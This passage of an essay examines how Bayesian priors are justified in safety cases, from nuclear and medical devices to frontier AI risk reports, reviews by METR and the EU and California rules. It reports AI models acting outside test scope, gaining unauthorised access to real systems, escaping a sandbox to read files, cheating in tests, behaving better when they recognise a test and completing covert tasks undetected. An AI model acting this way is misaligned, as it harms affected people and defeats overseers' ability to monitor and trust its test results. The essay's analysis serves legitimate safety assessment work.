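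The limit becomes very harsh after a failure. Suppose the device fails once in 200 tests and the manufacturer has justified only the 90% belief. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at p = 0, where a failure is impossible, so the observed failure reduces the probability of the claim to zero. Under the manufacturer's full prior, it would be 29%. The manufacturer could rule out p = 0 by also justifying a lower bound on the failure rate, but a bound of one in a million would raise the probability only to about 0.5%.

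The formula also assumes that tests are independent, but repeated tests of the same software may not be. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to cases where the assessor doubts that assumption.

### Should these replace disclosure?

A regulator that mainly wants to compare applicants has good reason to fix the prior. When NRC rates two plants, it knows that any difference between them did not come from the choice of prior. Conservative inference allows such comparisons only if applicants defend beliefs about the same values of p, because an applicant that chose different values would get a different limit from the same record. The launch rule is less suited to comparing applicants, since two operators can reasonably choose different comparison groups.

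None of these methods prevents manipulation. Under conservative inference, an applicant can overstate its one belief, because the method uses the stated probability unchanged and assumes the worst case only for what the applicant leaves unspecified. Reaching 95% takes about 830 clean tests with the 90% belief, but about 4,500 with the 25% belief that follows from the manufacturer's own prior. The word "conservative" could therefore reassure a reviewer who hasn't asked where the 90% came from. Still, one number is easier to question than a curve, and the applicant can support it with development records or a formal expert elicitation.

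Priors set by the regulator or chosen as the worst case also discard knowledge. NRC's prior uses the industry's average but does not reflect how much plants differ, and it is the same for a plant with new generators as for one with old generators. Conservative inference leaves out any belief too vague to state as a probability. An applicant that chooses its own prior can use all of this knowledge, which is the best argument for letting applicants choose.

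A fixed prior that doesn't fit the device can cause a large error. Suppose the regulator sets the prior from an industry mean. If that mean is 0.1%, the claim has a 76% probability after 200 clean tests. The probability is 66% with a mean of 0.2% and 88% with a mean of 0.05%. NRC's original averages were too high by a factor of two to four for some parts, so errors of this size are realistic.

A fixed prior therefore suits parts that many operators use and report on, because the regulator can keep checking the average. One-off software has no such average, so conservative inference suits it. In both settings, a regulator could use the method alongside disclosure. For the device, the manufacturer would report 76% under its own prior, the result under the regulator's prior, and 70% if it defends only two points on its curve. The manufacturer would still have to justify those two points, and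 the regulator would have to publish the data behind its prior.

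## What numerical claims AI safety cases make now

Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to publish their own safety arguments. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, and OpenAI is working towards safety cases for its training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about such cases as nascent. The use of numbers in them is also at an early stage.

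Developers may describe likelihood by reporting how often a model misbehaved in tests, by using outside experts' probabilities in a risk model, or by grading a risk with a word such as "low". In its reports, Anthropic uses words rather than numbers for its most important claims, which are about whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

### Risks graded in words

Anthropic first graded risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report examined misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, and concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* extended the grading to four kinds of risk.

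| Risk | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up technical progress dangerously | Very low |
| A model helps someone make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| A model helps someone make novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

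The summary gives no probability ranges for these grades, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Anthropic is more specific about severity. It prioritizes sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example an increase of half or more.

In August, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the evidence raised the estimate, but not by how much. The incidents would have roughly tripled the odds if the two grades stood for 1% and 3%, but raised them about fiftyfold if the grades stood for 0.1% and 5%.

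### A prior without a number

Anthropic's argument in February about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, has a Bayesian structure. It rests mainly on three claims about dangerous goals that a model would pursue consistently, and the first even has the title "Prior expectations":

- Claim 1: a model that Anthropic trains with its current methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
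- Claim 2: Anthropic's tests found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
- Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.

Claim 1 is the prior and Claim 2 is the data. Claim 3 concerns the likelihood, because it implies that the tests would rarely miss a model with dangerous goals. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to have such goals.

The next table puts invented numbers on these words. It assumes that a model without dangerous goals always passes.

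| Prior probability of dangerous goals | Chance that a model with such goals passes | Probability of such goals after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.2% |

In every row, a reasonable person could call the first column "relatively unlikely" and the second "very unlikely", yet the results differ by a factor of about 80.

Anthropic bases its prior first on experience with earlier models. People had used Claude Opus 4.5 widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, without anyone reporting signs of consistent misaligned goals. Device makers similarly borrow from the previous version of a product. Anthropic says the earlier model must have had similar training, must not be dramatically less capable, and must have a record free of significant warning signs. It adds that the argument would not cover all its future models.

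The second ground is that training gave Opus 4.6 little incentive to seek power. Anthropic trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic considers these tasks too narrow to reward power-seeking. To check, it asked Opus 4.5 to score each set of tasks from 0 to 100 for incentives to seek power. No score was above 18, apart from a small minority of cases in which the grading failed to run. These scores are not probabilities, and the grader was closely related to the model being assessed.

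Anthropic's third ground is its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose. Those models tended to misbehave inconsistently or to admit what they were doing when pressed. In one case, researchers needed intensive extra training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden objective. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also counts some evidence twice. It supports Claim 1 partly with evidence from Opus 4.6's own alignment assessment, which it takes as a sign that training had given the model good values, and the same assessment is the evidence for Claim 2. In a numerical analysis, this would be the same error as adjusting a prior to fit the results and then updating it with them. The error is harder to spot here because no figure changes when the evidence is used a second time.

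### How four "unlikelys" make a "very unlikely"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August splits the misalignment argument into eight claims, several of them with graded subclaims. It focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly, and still unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

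- experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely";
- experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely";
- the training that these models actually received makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Whether the four lines of evidence, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far they overlap. Suppose that, for someone who began at even odds, each "unlikely" line alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 35%. If the four are independent, the analyst can multiply the odds to get 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, a probability of about 1.8%. If all four share a single weakness, the combined probability may be no lower than 20%.

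The evidence could share a weakness, since most of it is an absence of observed misbehaviour, which means little if the models can hide what they do. Anthropic's first claim in August is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so a mistake there would weaken several of the other claims. The even starting odds are also an assumption, and someone who started at 10% would reach a much lower figure from the same evidence.

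### What outside reviewers agreed to

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also disclosed that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

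That is an update expressed in words rather than numbers, and it is unusually open because the reader can see which evidence produced some of the confidence. How much those weeks should count depends on whether misalignment would have become apparent by then. Anthropic thinks a model could in principle hide its intentions for many months, but considers this very unlikely at current capability levels.

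METR was less satisfied with the February section on automated research, and judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its grade of "very low". The grade may still be right, because METR rates the rigour of a claim separately from its own agreement with it, much as a drug reviewer may find a prior poorly documented and still expect the drug to work.

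The August section on misalignment had the widest gap between reviewers' agreement with the conclusion and the support they found for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

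So Anthropic and its reviewers both said "low," but partly for different reasons. A reader who saw only the shared answer would miss this difference, which matters for the next report. Confidence based on limited capability should fall as models improve, even if no alignment test finds a problem, whereas confidence in the training methods could carry over to a new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The public version left out examples that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

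Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI set out its plans in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

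That difficulty also affects priors. If each generation of models behaves in new ways, the record of earlier generations provides less information about the next, and a developer has to discount it by an amount that nobody knows well.

The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. It also reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That number is useful and testable, but it measures the speed of a safeguard. To estimate risk from it, OpenAI would also need the probability that someone notices the problem in time to give the order, and an estimate of how much harm a model could do in 35 seconds.

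### Misbehaviour that someone has counted

Test results are the easiest numbers to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a simulated network and asked it to retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

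Nine in 43 is 21%. A flat prior gives an estimate of 22%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The reference prior Beta(0.5, 0.5) also gives 22%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. As with the safety device, the prior matters most when no failures have been recorded. If none of the 43 runs had gone wrong, the flat prior would give 2.2% and the reference prior 1.1%.

Even 22% is an estimate only for the conditions of that test. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. All 43 runs used the same challenge, so the interval does not reflect how the rate might vary between challenges.

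A second set of incidents shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. During other cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems after a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for such incidents. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The second covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

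| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First search, about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Flagged in the second search, 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All of the second search, about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first and last rates differ by a factor of about 2,500. Choosing among the rates resembles a rocket operator's choice of comparison flights. The first rate is the most relevant for a model doing a cyber test with a live connection. The last includes a huge number of transcripts in which no such incident could have happened.

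The counts also depend on how well the search works. Finding the four incidents again is only modest evidence that it works well, because a search that caught half of such cases would catch all four 6% of the time. The four may also be easier to detect than any that both searches missed.

Anthropic presents these results as counts, with no prior. Some statisticians want to make priors explicit in AI testing. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a framework with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to tests with more than two possible outcomes. A tester would report the posterior average with an interval, call one model better than another only if their intervals do not overlap, and keep sampling until the intervals narrow to a preset width. Testers could also reuse earlier evidence where they can justify it, which would raise the same questions about borrowing that arise in drug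 trials. AISI's framework, HiBayES (2025), applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations so that testers can borrow evidence between related tests.

These methods are far from standard. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a statistical tool that uses conventional methods, even though one of the intervals it recommends favours Bayesian ones. The paper says that testers commonly report no uncertainty at all, or run statistics directly on raw scores from an AI judge. Debating which vague prior to use would be an improvement on that practice.

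### Probabilities that experts supply

Researchers cannot estimate the yearly damage from criminals who use AI by counting past behaviour, so some ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement because these risks have few precedents. It cites the NRC's use of elicitation as an example to follow, and predicts that risk models will depend less on experts as evaluations improve.

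Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the idea for SaferAI, a research organisation. They built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The method takes four main steps.

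1. The researchers estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, from threat reports and past cases. One expert reviews each model.
2. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to represent AI capability. One is Cybench, which has 40 hacking challenges, and the other is BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
3. Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and state how sure they are.
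4. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' distributions and combines them into a distribution for the damage.

Nine cybersecurity experts took part in step 3, in two rounds with a discussion in between, but they covered only one of the nine attack models. For estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

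The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, and the hardest tasks represent the most capable systems. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and Claude 4.5 about 60%, so current models are at the end of the scale where the experts agreed least.

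The simulated experts gave roughly the same probabilities as the human experts, but they often predicted a much smaller effect from AI when estimating quantities. They were more certain than the humans, especially about highly capable systems. If they were also more certain when estimating values for the other attack models, the ranges in those models are narrower than human experts would have given.

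An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so modest differences between experts' estimates for each stage can become a large difference in their estimates for the whole attack. For an attack with eight stages, a 70% chance of success at each stage gives a 6% chance overall, and an 80% chance at each gives 17%, almost three times as high.

The models are Bayesian networks in which the benchmark score only selects which of the experts' estimates to use. They do not update a prior with data the way a drug trial does. No step compares the estimates with a count of real attacks that used AI, so the estimated effect of AI comes entirely from the prior. The benchmarks also miss some skills that matter, such as deceiving people, so the experts have to extrapolate.

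In seven of the nine models, AI systems available at the time of the study increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, but publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. This is the main advantage of their estimates over a grade of "low", because a critic can replace one factor and recalculate the damage.

### How sure can anyone be of the whole argument?

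Besides estimating each claim in a safety case, someone has to decide how much confidence the claims justify together. For this, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how far to trust it. They considered an argument that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm through cyber misuse. Assessors using the method check whether the logic is valid and whether the evidence supports each claim, then decide what to do about any remaining doubts.

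Putting a number on that confidence proved difficult, though Barrett and colleagues found that the attempt could improve the argument. Part of the difficulty is that small doubts about individual claims add up. If a case needs ten claims to be true and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the probability that all ten hold is about 60% when the doubts are independent. If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the assessor can be sure only that the probability is at least 50%.

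The 95% figures would come from expert judgement. A safety case with a number on every claim could therefore contain as many priors as claims, and an applicant would have to justify each prior that affected the conclusion.

### What European and Californian law requires

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning roughly those that could affect society on a large scale. The Act does not specify how providers should calculate a probability.

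A Code of Practice adds some detail to the Act. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act, so its role resembles that of the NRC's endorsed standard. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk with up-to-date methods. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range, or just a word such as "moderate". They must also justify accepting a risk and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment.

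California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mainly requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model, but they do not have to state a probability.

Neither law requires developers to disclose a prior or run a sensitivity analysis, and the Code doesn't either. The Code's requirement for justification is closest to the item on grounds, one of the four in FDA's draft. A developer could satisfy that requirement with an account like Anthropic's "Prior expectations", without indicating how much weight it gives those expectations.

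Developers are still working out how their safety documents relate to these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws by treating California's "catastrophic risks" and Europe's "systemic risks" under one heading. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Anthropic says its risk report may meet some legal requirements but was not designed to meet all of them, and it addresses the rest in separate documents.

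SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may unintentionally discourage developers from publishing numbers. If a developer publishes a probability of 0.1%, a critic can examine the calculation and perhaps show that the developer's own evidence pointed to 2%. It is much harder to show that "very low" was false, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer the phrase.

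## Applying the disclosure rules to an AI safety case

Suppose a developer publishes a probability anyway. The case below is hypothetical: the developer, its model and all its figures are invented.

The developer sells an AI agent that carries out tasks on a customer's computers with little supervision. The developer claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks end in a seriously harmful unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's records. The previous version of the agent completed 10,000 logged tasks without such an action, and the developer counts each of those tasks as if the new version had done it. The new version then completes 3,000 test tasks, also without one.

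### How the developer gets to 89%

The reference prior for an incident rate like this is Gamma(0.5, 0), which is equivalent to half an incident in zero tasks. Adding the old version's record of no incidents in 10,000 tasks gives the developer's prior, Gamma(0.5, 10,000).

1. The 3,000 clean test tasks raise the second parameter to 13,000. The first stays at 0.5.
2. The normal-curve shortcut from the device example works here too, with √(2 × tasks × 0.0001) as the square root.
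3. With 10,000 tasks the square root is 1.41 and the probability is 84%. With 13,000 it is 1.61 and the probability is 89%.

Under the reference prior, only the 3,000 test tasks count. The square root is 0.77 and the probability is 56%.

To reach 95% under the reference prior, the developer would need about 19,200 tasks without an incident, 16,200 more than it ran. Under its own prior, it would need about 9,200. Even a model that causes harm once in 20,000 tasks, half the claimed limit, has only a 38% chance of completing 19,200 without an incident. A single incident would raise the requirement under the reference prior to about 39,000 tasks.

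### The disclosure table

Suppose a regulator requires a probability of at least 85%. The developer could then answer FDA's main questions about the prior on one page.

| Item | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 agent tasks end in a seriously harmful unauthorised action |
| Prior | Gamma(0.5, 10,000 tasks), fixed before testing, with a mean of 1 in 20,000 |
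| What the prior implies for a million tasks | 50 harmful actions on average, and a 10% chance of none |
| Source used | 10,000 customer tasks by the previous version, no incidents, full weight |
| Source excluded | 2,000 pilot tasks by the previous version with wider permissions, one incident |
| Reason for borrowing | Without the old record, 85% would take about 10,400 clean test tasks |
| Weight of the prior | 10,000 tasks and 0.5 incidents (pseudo-counts), against 3,000 tasks observed |
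| Probability of the claim | 84% before testing, 89% after |
| Same tests, reference prior | 56% |
| Conflict | None found. Two incidents would have signalled one, but a model at five times the limit would have produced two or more only 44% of the time |
| Other priors | 79% with the old record at half weight, 61% with the pilot included, 54% with one more incident in the old record |
| Tipping point | The old record must count at 0.74 of full weight or more |
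| Chance that a model at exactly 1 in 10,000 passes | 74% |
| Other uses of the old record | It also supports the developer's claim about data leaks |

The line about the excluded pilot is probably the most useful one for a reviewer. The developer has a reasonable argument for excluding it, because customers never get the pilot's wider permissions, but including it would lower the result from 89% to 61%.

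The reason for borrowing is the weakest entry. FDA asks sponsors whether a design without borrowing would be feasible, and a company with a drug for children with lupus can fairly answer that there are too few patients. An AI developer that needs 7,400 more tasks can often run them. To justify borrowing, it would have to show that realistic new tasks are scarce or expensive to write. Borrowing also makes the tests nearly redundant, because about 360 clean tasks would have been enough to pass with this prior.

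### What counts as one task?

In a drug trial, the patient is usually the obvious unit. AI developers have several units to choose from, and the same number can mean very different things in each. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is 1 in 10,000, the same figure as in the hypothetical claim. But a completion is normally a single response, and an agent may produce dozens of them in one task. At 50 completions per task, with incidents falling independently, the same ceiling would allow an incident in as many as 1 task in 200. (Anthropic describes these incidents as attempts to finish the user's task, so many would not meet the claim's definition of serious harm.)

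The same problem affects the old record. If the previous version took 20 actions in a typical task and the new one takes 100, then 10,000 old tasks offered as many opportunities for harm as 2,000 new ones. Counting the old record as 2,000 tasks gives the claim a probability of 68%.

Repeated tasks also inflate the count. Suppose the 3,000 tests were 300 different tasks, each run ten times. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results. For example, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post on tests that tempt models to cheat, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in almost every test environment, and that two environments produced most of the cheating. A test suite without those two would have made the model look almost perfectly honest.

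If ten runs of a task provide no more information than one, the developer has effectively run only 300 tests. The result under the reference prior falls from 56% to 19%. Under the developer's own prior it falls only from 89% to just under 85%, because that prior supplies most of the information. A reviewer who saw only the main result would therefore see little change, even though the effective number of tests had fallen by nine-tenths.

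Somebody also has to decide which actions were seriously harmful. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. If something similar happened in the hypothetical tests and a reviewer rated it as serious, the probability of the claim would drop from 89% to 54%. The developer should therefore define serious harm before testing and have someone else apply the definition.

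### When the model can recognise a test

FDA's rules on borrowing mostly treat the new data as reliable and require the prior to be justified. In an AI safety case, the new data may need discounting too, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in normal use.

Many models can recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did not rely on models' answers,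 and found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied.

The evidence that models act on this recognition is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study that tested 25 models for a compliance gap, which is a difference in how readily a model goes along with requests when it believes it is being observed. Only five had a gap above 1%.

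That is reassuring about common behaviour, but much less so about rare harm. One percentage point is 100 times the rate the developer claims, so a gap too small to notice in such a study could still make the claim false.

The newest evidence is more worrying but weaker. peralice tested Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence that told the model it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The result comes from this one environment, and the post describes the work as very tentative.

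Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion but don't establish the size of the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, in either direction.

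The developer can include this uncertainty in its calculation. If harmful actions are *r* times as common in real use as in tests, each clean test task counts as 1/*r* of a real one. With *r* = 5, the 3,000 tests count as 600 real tasks. Under the reference prior, the probability of the claim is then 27%, and reaching 95% would take about 96,000 clean tests. The developer's own result stays just above 85%, but only because the old record came from customers. If the old tasks had also been tests, the result would be 53%.

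Nobody knows the right value of *r*. Peralice's experiment suggests about five, but it compared an announced test with an unannounced one, and the model may have suspected that the unannounced one was also a test. The value could even be below 1 because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave worse in a simulation if it realises that its actions have no consequences. A developer could at least disclose the value it assumed and the value at which its claim would fail, which is about 8 for the hypothetical developer, whose old record came from customers.

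A safety case could also disclose how easily the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a developer's model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. But the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic found in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware. The choice of real transcripts for comparison matters too. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, which model had written them accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

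### Earlier models as evidence for a more capable one

Most medical devices change in small steps from one version to the next, but AI models may not. Anthropic lists, as one limitation of its August 2026 risk report, the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

Peralice's experiment shows how an older model's record could mislead. The sentence announcing the test sharply cut Fable 5.2's cheating but lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A developer that relied on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that announcing a test has little effect on cheating. Fable 5.2 also cheated less often than Fable 5.1 without the announcement, so it looked safer even though its test results were harder to interpret.

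Unlike a drug or a valve, an AI model may be able to avoid detection, and a more capable model may be better at it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If monitoring catches only half of all harmful actions, a clean record of 3,000 tasks provides about as much evidence of safety as 1,500 clean tasks under perfect monitoring.

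The developer could test how relevant its old record is by checking how well each earlier version's incident rate had predicted the next one's. If some versions had four times the incident rate of their predecessors, a cautious analyst would count the 10,000 old tasks as 2,500, and the claim would have a probability of 71%. A company with only three or four comparable releases would learn little from this check, but it should report that too.

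### Turning an expert's probability into a number of tasks

A developer without a usable record might ask a panel of experts instead. Suppose the panel is 84% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The developer has to report the weight of that opinion as a number of tasks, but many gamma priors assign the claim a probability of 84%, and they correspond to different numbers of tasks.

| Imaginary incidents | Imaginary tasks | Probability of the claim after 3,000 clean tasks | After one incident in 3,000 tasks |
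|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 93% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 89% | 54% |
| 1 | 18,500 | 88% | 63% |
| 2 | 33,100 | 88% | 70% |

The panel's opinion could be given the same weight as 1,200 tasks or 33,100 tasks. The choice makes little difference while there are no incidents, but a large difference after one.

The developer could narrow the choice by also asking how likely the rate is to exceed 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit. The probability is 1.7% under the prior in the first row and below 1 in 100,000 under the prior in the second. Few experts would be that certain about a new AI agent. The second prior, which the developer adopted from its old record, gives such a low probability because it treats all 10,000 old tasks as exact evidence about a different model.

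The developer could also ask the panel what it would believe after one incident in 3,000 tasks. If the experts say their confidence would drop to about 30%, the first row fits their beliefs best. The disclosure table should label the resulting number as elicited, because it reflects how firmly the experts hold their opinion and does not come from tasks that anyone ran.

### When the risk is a product of judgements

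Many safety cases divide a risk into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the developer asks its experts to estimate the chance that the agent attempts a seriously harmful action during a task and the chance that the safeguards fail to stop the attempt. Their middle estimates are 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, which multiply to 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit. The experts are 90% sure that each true value lies within a factor of five of their estimate.

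If each estimate follows a lognormal distribution, the probability of the claim takes three steps.

1. On the scale of natural logarithms, each estimate has a standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.645, or 0.98.
2. If the errors in the two are independent, their product has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.98, or 1.38.
3. The limit is twice the middle estimate. Since ln 2 is 0.69, the limit lies 0.50 standard deviations above the middle, which gives the claim a probability of 69%.

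If the two errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add up to 1.96 and the probability is 64%. The average risk is a bigger problem because it exceeds the limit whether the errors are independent (about 1 in 7,700) or perfectly correlated (about 1 in 2,900), even though the median estimate is well within the limit.

Now suppose the developer runs enough tests to establish that the first factor is almost exactly 1 in 200. The probability of the claim rises to 76% and stops there, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second factor, which nobody has tested. A single effective sample size for the whole calculation would hide this. The developer should report the weight of the prior separately for each factor, along with any assumption that affects both.

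Anthropic's August report has a similar structure, with words in place of numbers. The online explainer *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* describes how the report splits the expected harm from each kind of misalignment into three factors. For unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, it lists one factor as "very low", one as "somewhat low" and one as ungraded. Many of the grades rest on the report's first claim, about covert capabilities, so the case of linked errors is the better guide to how far the product of the three factors could be wrong.

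### Would a fixed or worst-case prior work better?

The regulator could instead choose the prior, or ask the developer to defend a few beliefs and assume the worst about the rest. The table shows each approach applied to the 3,000 clean tasks.

| Approach | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Developer's prior | 89% |
| Worst case, if the developer defends an 84% chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 and a 35% chance that it is at most 1 in 100,000 | 86% |
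| Worst case, if it defends only the first of these | 84% |
| Regulator's prior with a mean of 1 in 5,000 | 71% |
| Reference prior | 56% |

The worst-case results are higher than the result under the regulator's prior because the method takes the developer's stated beliefs as given. Here, those beliefs come from the old record that a reviewer would want to question.

A prescribed prior avoids this, but AI developers have no pool of incident reports like the one behind the NRC's averages, so the 1 in 5,000 above is a guess. If the regulator guessed 1 in 20,000 instead, its prior would match the developer's and give the same 89%.

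Neither disclosure nor a prescribed prior helps when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which affects the data. If harmful actions are five times as common in real use as in tests, the result under the regulator's prior falls from 71% to 57%. For now, disclosure is the better choice for a claim like this one, with the developer's result shown next to the result under the reference prior. A prescribed prior would become more attractive once developers report incidents in a common format.

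### Objections from the AI industry

A developer might object that 89% is more precise than the evidence justifies. The disclosure table partly addresses this by printing 54%, 56% and 61% on the same page, so readers can see how much uncertainty remains. Replacing the number with a word such as "low" would hide at least as much uncertainty. But every figure in the table assumes that the tasks are independent and that tests resemble real use, so the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. The developer should add the result under a less favourable assumption about the tests and give all percentages as whole numbers.

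Writing the table would add little work to a report like Anthropic's August one, which already runs to 186 pages. Preparing the table's contents would take longer, because someone has to sort out repeated tasks, record what was excluded and have outsiders rate the severity of incidents. A regulator could limit the disclosure duty to claims that a developer relies on when deciding to release a model.

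A more serious worry is that developers would stop publishing numbers. If the duty applied only to numerical claims, a company could write "very unlikely" and owe no explanation. The duty should therefore depend on how a claim is used, whatever its form. A developer that prefers words could state the probability range it means by them and answer the same questions about grounds, weight, conflict and sensitivity. Even without numbers, it can say whether its conclusion would hold without the previous model's record.

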